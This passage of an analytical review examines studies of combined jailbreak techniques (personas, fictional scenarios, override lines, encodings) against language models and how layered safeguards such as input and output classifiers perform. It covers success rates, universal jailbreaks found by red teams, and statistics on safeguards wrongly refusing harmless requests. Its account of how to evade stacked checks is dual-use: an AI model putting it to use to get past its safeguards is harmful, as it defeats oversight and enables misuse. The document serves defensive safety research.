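A second possible reason is that combining two familiar tricks makes an attack easier to recognise. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's open guardrail system for AI agents, notes that common jailbreak techniques are often explicit and repetitive, which helps a classifier that looks for patterns. For example, a translated request may look more suspicious if it opens with an order to ignore all previous instructions. The blanket refusals of Claude v1.3 under a role-play prompt are consistent with this explanation. But Bugnot and colleagues did not measure how recognisable their prompts were as attacks, so this remains a conjecture about their results.

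Researchers can rule out erasure by choosing techniques that leave the request fully recoverable. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) took 20 reversible text encodings and applied random sequences of them to harmful requests. On average, a random sequence was about as effective as a single encoding. Huang inferred this from similar results in 25 attempts with random sequences and 20 with single encodings, and did not compare each sequence with the individual encodings in it. The encodings also all disguise text in much the same way, so we can learn little from the result about combining a persona with a story. It does suggest that combinations can fail to help even when later steps don't erase earlier ones.

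### Problems with the measured gains

Bugnot and colleagues tested for a gain by comparing success rates on different sets of requests. They scored the single techniques on all 520 requests, but scored each pair only on those in which both techniques were still recognisable after two rewritings. Those requests may be unusually easy or unusually hard to jailbreak.

An invented example shows how this could reverse a result. Suppose technique *A* succeeds on 20 per cent of all 520 requests, technique *B* succeeds on fewer, and both remain recognisable in only 130 requests when combined. If the pair succeeds on 39 of these, its rate is 30 per cent and it passes the test. But *A* alone might have succeeded on 52 of the same 130 requests, or 40 per cent, in which case adding *B* lowered the success rate. If the 130 requests were harder than average, the comparison would instead hide a real gain.

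The researchers acknowledge that uneven completeness can bias the success rates, and they removed the pairs with the fewest complete prompts to reduce the instability. Removing those pairs helps with small samples, but the remaining pairs are still measured on different requests from the single techniques. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates support a conclusion only if they estimate quantities worth comparing. They give the analogy of a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not fix that flaw. The researchers could fix the mismatch here simply by recalculating each single technique's rate on the requests that the pair kept.

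Bugnot and colleagues also counted any positive difference as a gain, however small, and did not test for statistical significance. Suppose that the true success rate is 10 per cent for both a single technique measured on 520 requests and a pair measured on 134. Treating the samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/520 + 1/134)) ≈ 0.029

A difference of up to about 6 percentage points could then easily arise by chance. Many single techniques in the study scored below 10 per cent, so a gain of this size could look like a large relative improvement.

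How a researcher runs the test can matter as much as the sample size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. If two techniques combined beat the stronger one alone by 2 points in a single run, the combination could easily fall behind in another run with a different judge.

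Chance does not undermine the general conclusion, though. If every pair the researchers kept had the same underlying success rate as its stronger technique, random variation would put about half of them ahead, or about 25 per cent of all 132 pairs. The observed share was 5 to 14 per cent. The typical pair therefore probably did worse than its stronger technique, unless the mismatch between the sets of requests put the pairs at a large disadvantage.

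The finding that no pair gained on all three models is weaker evidence. If success on one model were unrelated to success on another, the reported rates would imply fewer than one such pair among the 132 on average. The result fits the researchers' explanation that each model has its own weaknesses, but it would look the same if many of the gains were noise.

### Techniques kept intact

In ordinary use, an attacker can combine two techniques without changing the wording of either, for example by adding a scenario after a persona. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested combinations of this kind in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario around the request, and a closing part with the task, rules and answer format. They then tested all eight combinations of including or omitting each part, keeping the wording and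 order of the remaining parts the same.

The following averages cover three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), two public sets of harmful requests and all four prompts.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.6% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% |
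| All three | 80.2% |

The persona and the scenario closely resemble a role-switch and a hypothetical frame. Each raised compliance by about 5 points or less alone, but together they raised it by almost 37. On average, the pair passes Bugnot and colleagues' validity test by more than 30 points, which is far too much to be due to chance.

Chowdhury and colleagues later added Qwen3 14B and calculated confidence intervals for the four models together. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised compliance by 38.4 points (95 per cent interval 36.8 to 40.1), and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 (51.9 to 55.4). The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. Resolving every uncertain label against their result would still leave gains of 9.9 and 17.9 points.

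The study also found signs of diminishing returns. Without a persona, the scenario raised compliance by 35.0 points more when the closing instructions were present than when they were absent. With a persona, it raised compliance by 9.2 points less when they were present. Adding a technique cannot raise compliance much when a prompt already obtains harmful answers most of the time. However, the doubtful labels could reverse the sign of either figure, so the contrast between them is much less certain than the two large gains.

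Automatic rewriting may explain why pairs fail in one study, and intact wording may explain why they succeed in the other, but the studies also built their single techniques differently, in a way that favours opposite results. Bugnot and colleagues wrote each single technique as a complete attack and then let the second step damage the first. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote complete combined prompts and cut them into parts, so their single techniques are fragments that nobody designed to work alone. A persona written as a complete attack might raise compliance by more than 3.7 points, which would shrink the apparent benefit of combining it with a scenario.

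The studies also used different models. Chowdhury and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are a poor guide to the latest commercial systems. But these models did refuse most plain requests from AdvBench, which both studies used. They complied with between 0 and 4.5 per cent of these requests without any role play, and between 85.9 and 97.3 per cent with the full prompts. The low success of automatic pairs is no reason to expect the same of combinations that a person has written to fit together.

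### When one successful combination is enough

A low share of successful pairs is little reassurance if the best pair often succeeds, because an attacker can discard the rest. If 5 to 14 per cent of pairs work better than either technique alone, an attacker choosing pairs at random would find one about every 7 to 20 tries. That is little work, and a program could automate it.

In Huang's experiment, a single random sequence of encodings had a low success rate against the Claude and GPT-4o models of 2024. When each request was tried with 25 different sequences, at least one succeeded on 83.8 to 91.2 per cent of requests, depending on the model. But trying 20 single encodings separately gave comparable results. The attacker benefited mainly from making many different attempts, and combining encodings was a convenient way to produce more of them.

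*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts that the highest success rate among the tested versions of an attack is a meaningful measure of threat. It adds that the same maximum can come from an attack that works in almost any version or from one that works only after a long search. The second kind takes the attacker more effort, but a defender who knows only the maximum cannot tell which one to prepare for.

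A targeted search may also find combinations that random pairing misses. *h4rm3l* (2024) describes a system that automatically builds jailbreaks from reusable parts. Across 10,460 generated attacks on six models, success generally rose with the number of parts, contrary to what Bugnot and colleagues later found for pairs. The system was searching for attacks that work, so the longer ones may have done better because the search chose their parts well. The trend is therefore an unreliable measure of what an extra technique adds to a given prompt, but it is more informative about a capable attacker, who would also choose the parts carefully.

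Bugnot and colleagues likewise present their study design as a way to establish a lower bound on the threat from combined attacks, because the attacker could not choose pairs in response to the model's answers, try longer sequences or polish the wording. They expect adaptive attackers to do better.

This is right if the threat means the success of the best available combination. A more skilled attacker could reproduce any real success in the study, and skill and extra attempts can only add to the total. But the share of pairs that outperform their component techniques could rise above or fall below the study's 5 to 14 per cent as attackers improve, even while their best attack becomes more dangerous. A skilled attacker would also write stronger single techniques, which would raise the standard that each pair has to beat, and some of the gains in the study may be noise.

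On gpt-4-turbo, an attacker had little reason to combine techniques, because a story alone worked on nearly half of the requests. Combinations matter more when a model resists every technique used alone. For most of the study's 12 techniques, the only evidence about that case comes from the automatic pairs. A developer who has fixed the weakness to stories cannot assume that the remaining pairs will stay as weak as they were, because the fix changes the model.

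## The view that layered safeguards decide the outcome

Chowdhury and colleagues, like Shida and colleagues, ran their combined attacks on open models with no filters around them. Supporters of layered safeguards would expect such attacks to succeed, because an attacker facing a single defence needs only a prompt that gets past it. In their view, a separate check on the answer should block instructions for making a nerve agent, however many techniques the prompt combined.

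OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of three models from July 2026, describes such a system. OpenAI trains the models to refuse, and on two of them it runs activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. It also scans certain conversations to block unsafe output and looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. In OpenAI's tests without the other safeguards, the flagship model, Sol, resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. If so, most of the gain probably came from the checks around the model. But stricter checks stop more legitimate work, and OpenAI concedes that they cause friction for harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable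 model.

### What each layer should catch

The natural defence against an override is to train the model on which instructions take precedence. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers generated conversations in which a less trusted message contradicted a more trusted one, and trained a model to answer as though the less trusted one were absent. The model also became more resistant to kinds of attack left out of its training.

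OpenAI's newer models do well on a related test, in which an attacker plants contrary instructions in material the model fetches from outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. When the planted text arrived through search and function calls, the score rose from 0.423 to 0.910. But these were known attacks, and a model should give text from a web page less authority than a user's message, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how the models handle overrides that users type themselves.

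Training on precedence does little against a persona or story that contradicts no instruction. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, should help. It teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. First, a model with the policy in its prompt generates reasoning and answers for many requests. The developers then train on these examples with the policy removed, so that the model has to recall it, and afterwards reward answers that a second model, with access to the policy, rates highly. A rule against giving instructions for explosives applies equally to a chemist in a novel, and a model that works through the rule may notice this. But its reasoning still depends on a prompt that the attacker wrote, including any false claims about who is asking and why.

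Classifiers that check the model's answer should work against all three techniques, because they can block the answer even if the override, the persona and the story have all had their intended effect on the model. Activation classifiers look for signs inside the network that the model is handling dangerous material, which may help when an attacker has told the model to avoid telltale words.

### Constitutional Classifiers

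Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known example of this last layer. In the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic began with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the system should permit and restrict. A language model used the list to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

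Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions.

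The early version was unsuitable for general use because it was too expensive and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic therefore measured resistance to human experts on one version and low cost on another. In a public trial of a cheaper version in February 2025, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduces a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This matters for combined attacks because the 2025 output classifier judged the answer by itself and could pass one that looked harmless out of context. To save compute, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive second stage. Simple classifiers on the model's activations support the judgement. Anthropic reports that the system uses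 one-fortieth of the compute needed to run its full conversation-reading classifier on everything, and that it refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability.

Neither paper compares combined attacks with the same techniques used separately. The low attack success rates are some evidence for layered safeguards in general, but they support the claim about combinations only to the extent that the testers' best attacks were combinations.

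### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that an attack must get past three layers, and that each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks. The share that gets past all three is

P(all miss) = P(1st misses) × P(2nd misses, given that the 1st did) × P(3rd misses, given that both did)

Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their errors are independent, so that an attack that gets past one layer is no more or less likely to get past the others, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, get through. If all three layers miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing and 10 per cent get through. If every attack is caught by at least one layer, none get through. A developer who has tested each layer alone knows only that the share is between 0 and 10 per cent.

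A small class of difficult attacks is enough to bring the figure much closer to the upper end. Say that each layer misses 90 per cent of the attacks in a class that makes up 5 per cent of the total. To keep its overall miss rate at 10 per cent, each layer must then miss about 5.8 per cent of the rest. Even if the errors are independent within each class, the share that gets through is

0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 3.7 per cent

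This is 37 times the figure for full independence, and it applies only if attackers draw from the two classes at random. An attacker who has learned to write only the difficult kind would get past the same three layers about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can limit the number of attempts by watching for patterns across conversations and closing suspicious accounts, though this does not change the chance that each attempt succeeds.

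Some arrangements of checks let through more attacks than either check would alone. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the second stage checks only what the first flags, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently missed 10 per cent of attacks, 19 per cent would get through. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges very freely and leave the second to clear the harmless ones.

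False alarms also accumulate. If any of three layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones, together they block almost 3 per cent of harmless requests when their errors are independent and only 1 per cent when they coincide. Developers want the errors to be independent because that catches more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

### Why a combined attack may defeat several layers at once

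The layers all face the same attack, and the independence calculation would be reasonable only if each faced its own randomly chosen one. The layers may also be language models trained on similar text, sometimes with the same examples of harm. A story that leads the chat model to treat a request as innocent may lead the input classifier to do the same.

An attacker can also aim a different part of the prompt at each layer, just as an override, a persona and a story might each weaken a different reason for refusing. Testing each part alone would again give low success rates, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the layers fail independently.

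Differences in ability between the layers can also help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, points out that a capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, here between a model and its monitor.

The opposite effect is also possible. Additions that help an attack get past the model may make it easier for the input classifier to detect, and an answer disguised well enough to pass the output classifier may be of little use to the attacker. Each layer adds another demand that the same prompt must satisfy. This is the best argument for the layered view, but it holds only if the demands conflict, which has to be measured for each system.

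### Measuring defences together

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026) is the most direct test of whether layered defences multiply each other's protection. Jiale Luo and Eric Han of the National University of Singapore began with 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences screen the prompt, alter it (for instance, by adding a safety reminder) or screen the answer. Luo and Han kept five strong, representative attacks, gave each type of attack a fixed number of queries, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. They recommend three arrangements of defences, depending on what the developer values most.

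| Defences | Reduction in ASR | Loss of answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards, a safety reminder, three answer guards | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Two prompt guards, two answer guards | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two prompt guards that need little memory | 86.7% | 9.6% | None |

The reductions are averages over the five attacks on two old and easily broken models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Luo and Han measured the loss of quality on ordinary requests to three other models. When they then tried the same arrangements on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new harmful requests, the reductions were between 84.8 and 100 per cent.

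Ordinary users would notice the larger arrangements of defences because they refuse some harmless requests. On 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the two newer models refused none without the added defences. The smallest arrangement refused 1.2 per cent, and the two larger ones refused between 7.2 and 8.0 per cent. Most everyday requests don't closely resemble harmful ones, so these rates would be far too high as estimates for normal traffic.

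The results for individual guards allow a rough check on independence. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, reduced attack success by 67.0 per cent when it screened answers alone, and a similar classifier called WildGuard reduced it by 70.8 per cent. Independent errors would give a joint reduction of

1 − (0.330 × 0.292) ≈ 90.4 per cent

The measured reduction was 83.7 per cent, so the pair let through 16.3 per cent of the original successes. That share would have been 9.6 per cent if the guards' misses were independent, and 29.2 per cent if Llama Guard had caught nothing that WildGuard missed. The gap from independence was wider with four answer guards, where the measured reduction was 87.6 per cent and the expected one about 97 per cent. The third and fourth guards together added only about 4 points.

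Because these calculations use averages, they can't show whether the guards err together on every attack or whether one or two of the five attacks defeat them all. Either way, a developer who judges the stack by the guards' separate miss rates will think it safer than it is. Spreading the guards over different stages didn't clearly help. Two guards on the prompt and two on the answer achieved 94.6 per cent, while four on the prompt achieved 95.4 per cent but reduced quality more.

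The study is less informative about combined techniques. Luo and Han dropped attacks based on a fixed persona, which worked less well than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and did not break the remaining attacks into parts. They picked the five attacks for their strength against models with no added defences, so an attacker who tailored prompts to the guards would probably do better than the table suggests.

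### Four checkpoints

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) treated a model's safeguards as four checkpoints in a row, which examine the words of the prompt, the intent behind it, the words of the answer and the purpose the answer could serve. They wrote 13 attack techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and used them with 81 harmful requests to test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 3,312 cases.

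A judge rated each answer on a four-step scale from full refusal to full compliance. In the weighted score, a refusal that leaks some details earns a third of a point, and an answer that provides most of what the attacker wanted earns two-thirds. The table shows this score first, with the rate of full compliance in brackets.

| Target of the technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
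| None (plain request) | 7% (2%) | 7% (2%) | 21% (11%) |
| Words of the prompt | 10% (3%) | 8% (3%) | 22% (12%) |
| Intent of the prompt | 62% (7%) | 45% (3%) | 72% (33%) |
| Words of the answer | 87% (61%) | 51% (24%) | 78% (34%) |
| Purpose of the answer | 82% (47%) | 80% (39%) | 78% (33%) |

The techniques in the last two rows combine the kind of legitimate-sounding frame used to disguise the prompt's intent with a further change to the question or the form of the answer. On GPT-5, full compliance rose from 7 per cent with a frame alone to 61 per cent when the attack also targeted the words of the answer. On Gemini, it rose by one percentage point. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that the later rows reflect a cumulative effect. They did not test the added change without the frame, so we can't tell from their figures whether that change needed the frame to work.

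Disguising individual characters, by contrast, worked less well than asking plainly. On Gemini, swapping letters for similar-looking symbols reduced the weighted score from 21.4 to 14.8 per cent. Claude sometimes pointed out an attempt to split up a request, then refused it. A technique that a model recognises can evidently make an attack less likely to succeed, and defenders would hope for the same effect when several techniques are combined.

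The researchers conclude that safeguards on the answer are the weakest. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because they used the models through the developers' programming interfaces and could not see which checks were running. They describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction and do not claim that the systems are built this way. A high score against the "words of the answer" checkpoint may mean that a filter failed, or that there was no such filter for that kind of request. If there was none, the result fits the layered view fairly well, since refusal training was the only safeguard at work.

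The study's judge also received the category of harm instead of the original request. Some of the techniques turn a request for a harmful method into a question about how to detect it, so the judge could count a proper answer to the new question as a leak. The judge agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 sampled answers, but it was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested. The study included no harmless requests, so a model could do well by refusing too much.

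### Dedicated experts still get through

The most serious objection to the layered view is that experts keep breaking systems with many layers. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI does report progress in how much effort a jailbreak takes. It compared how long an expert needed to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a newly developed attack. AISI says such progress came after several companies added more layers of safeguards, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and fixed known jailbreaks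 faster.

A comparison of two systems can't separate these causes. The system that was broken in 10 minutes may have fallen so quickly largely because of one unrepaired weakness, which a developer could fix without adding a layer. But Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers have also become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress. If the safeguards that held for 7 hours faced a better team, they improved by more than the raw times indicate.

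Variation within a single model is better evidence that layered safeguards decide the outcome. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to break one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, and he attributes the difference to the company's investment in protecting particular subjects. Across models, AISI found almost no relation between capability and resistance (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

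Later tests have continued to find universal jailbreaks. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI reported a time of seven hours in 2025, but that was for biology, so the two figures don't form a trend. The security company Penligent says that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

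*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nonetheless withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's tests. A system can withstand a fixed or inexpensive set of attacks and still fall to specialists who keep revising theirs. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, so layers may keep out most attackers but not all. The gap between novices and experts could narrow if attackers automate the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to break a system are a poor measure of how well it resists automated attacks.

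AISI's trends report is strong evidence that layered safeguards don't stop every attack. It gives times and outcomes without separating combined attacks from single ones, so it is weak evidence about whether combining techniques is what defeats the safeguards.

OpenAI has since strengthened the innermost layer, the model itself. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share the model fails to refuse has fallen from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of nearly five. If the other layers err independently of the model, the share that gets through the whole system should fall by the same factor. But the total may hardly change if the attacks that still work on Astra are also the ones its classifiers miss.

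## What tests of combined attacks on current models found

Most studies comparing combined and single attacks used old or small models. In 2026, two projects attacked current commercial models with combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations against the flagship models of four companies, and an independent researcher ran one combination against 23 models.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

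Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and public forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 reinforce an attack, 17 change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it, and 6 are follow-up messages. Each combination has one technique that carries the request, a selection of reinforcing techniques, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. These limits still allow more than 100 million possible attacks.

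The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer specified 500 more by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice and leaving out those that don't, but did not tune them to any particular model. Both sets cover the 23 request-carrying techniques about evenly, so the handmade set could not consist only of variations on a favourite attack.

Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the researchers filtered the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and each of the five fields. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the field and counted any that succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them as a universal jailbreak. The first stage should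 discard few good attacks, because a combination that works 75 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of passing it. A combination that works 10 per cent of the time has about a 0.5 per cent chance.

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one field when FAR.AI ran the tests in June and July 2026.

| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 chosen by the red-teamer |
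|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every combination.

The share of combinations that work depends on who chooses them. On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random combinations reached the threshold, compared with more than three-quarters of the red-teamer's. A tester who looked only at typical combinations might therefore have thought the model fairly safe.

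The red-teamer's hand-picked jailbreaks mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more effectively. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five fields by average success rate, and the rankings for random and hand-picked jailbreaks were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.93). The hand-picked jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more fields, while random ones tended to work in only one. Random search may be an easy way to find where a model is weak, but it greatly understates how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

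The models' willingness to answer plain requests cannot explain these results. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests to each model ten times without any jailbreak, and counted the model as complying if at least one answer passed their three automated judges. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. When asked to classify the requests, the models labelled as harmful or blocked all of them except one explosives request sent to Grok 4.5. The weaker models still answered most requests in at least one field when the attacker used the right combination.

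The study has no results for any technique used alone, so it can't show how much of the success came from combining them. One of the 23 request-carrying techniques might reach 75 per cent by itself. The red-teamer also chose individually strong techniques, which would raise the success rate even if combining them had no effect. Testing the 23 techniques alone would have added only 920 queries per model to the 60,000 that the first stage used for combinations.

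### Why biology was different

Neither random search nor the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four current models, although Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had some in all four other fields. The companies' filters may explain the difference. Timm and colleagues recorded how often the system rejected a plain request before the model produced any answer. Gemini's system rejected 97 to 100 per cent of requests in biology and at most 2.8 per cent in any other field. Grok's rejected 81 to 83 per cent in biology and at most 39 per cent in any other field.

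This supports the layered view, as do the differences between subjects that Davies found within one model and the change between two versions of Grok. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other fields they worked about as well or better on the newer model. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed the weakness in biology without making the model more resistant in general.

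Filters that reject requests in advance can't explain all the resistance that FAR.AI found. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected fewer than 3 per cent of the plain chemical requests, yet no combination was universal there. Either the model itself refused or a later check stopped the answer. Grok's system rejected 39 per cent of the chemical requests, and some combinations still reached the threshold. These rates are for plain requests, and a combination that disguises a request may get past a filter that would have stopped the original.

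Timm and colleagues attribute the Claude and GPT models' resistance to combined attacks to more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, but Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models differently from SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, and the study cannot separate the two possible causes.

### How the judges' errors affect the count

FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes. The researchers calculated these rates after a second, blind review of every answer on which the judges and human labellers disagreed. That review changed 18 of the 84 disputed human labels, including those of five GPT-5.5 answers that labellers had first marked as successful jailbreaks.

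Missed successes matter more for a count of universal jailbreaks than for an average, because a combination has to pass a fixed threshold. If an attack really succeeds on a share *q* of requests, and the judges make errors at the same rates for every attack, the measured success rate is

measured rate = 0.764 × *q* + 0.023 × (1 − *q*)

*q* has to be about 98 per cent for the measured rate to reach 75 per cent. An attack that really worked on nine requests in ten would score about 69 per cent and would not count as universal.

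The problem is worse in biology, where the judges missed a third of the real successes and made no false positives, so an attack that worked on every request would score 67 per cent on average. That figure may be too low, because a strong jailbreak probably produces clearer answers that the judges miss less often. The judges recognised ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, so the threshold could be reached. Still, the biology zeros for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less certain than they look, and the totals in the other fields are probably too low.

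The error rates also don't show how many successful jailbreaks the judges would miss on the best-defended models. The human labellers checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after the second review, found no successful jailbreaks, so there were none to test the judges on.

### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI calculates its headline cost by dividing what it spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber alone.

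An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, however, and ten minor variants of one idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second cost, for an imagined attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. The attacker tests each on 8 requests and discards it if it succeeds on fewer than half. A survivor gets a full test on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75 per cent from one of 85 per cent with the usual statistical safeguards. In simplified form,

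cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *N* × *D*

Here *c* is the price of one query, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first test, *N* is the number of combinations the attacker expects to try before finding a universal one, and *D* is a correction for near-duplicates. If 5 per cent pass, the attacker needs fewer than 13 queries per combination on average, instead of 103. *D* equals 1 when the successful combinations share no distinctive techniques and rises as they become more similar, because the pool then contains fewer independent attacks.

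| Model | Cost with a first test | Cost without one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover the four fields other than biology. Both cost measures rank the models in the same order, and that order held under every variation of the settings the researchers tried. But the weak points within a model depend on the measure. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest field to attack in the headline figures and the most expensive of the four in the table. A developer deciding which field to repair first should not rely on either measure alone.

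The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, calculated from the fact that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. It is the same for both of the best-defended models and for biology on the other two. Skipping the first test multiplies the other costs several times but leaves this figure unchanged. The figure therefore reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched more than how strong any particular model is.

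The cost figures also include only the price of queries, not the red-teamer's time, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes, so lacking those tools would not stop every attacker. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale.

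FAR.AI intends to update the leaderboard when companies release major new models. The July results do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. No fixed combination was universal on Sol, so running the same set on Astra could hardly show an improvement, and harder attacks would be needed to tell the two models apart.

### One combination on 23 models

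The second project began by accident when an independent researcher, preparing to release a tool for safety research, noticed that one of its prompts could be turned into a reusable jailbreak. The conversion took two to three hours in September 2025. The jailbreak combined techniques that other people had published, including a persona and a fictional frame. The researcher withheld the prompt and released the test results a year later.

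The test used 179 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. The researcher sent each request to the models both on its own and inside the template, with no changes for particular models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers from 0 to 1, and only a 1 counted as a success. Where possible, the researcher tested each model twice, once with little or no reasoning before the answer and once with a high level of reasoning. The table shows the template's success rate on some of the models.

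| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

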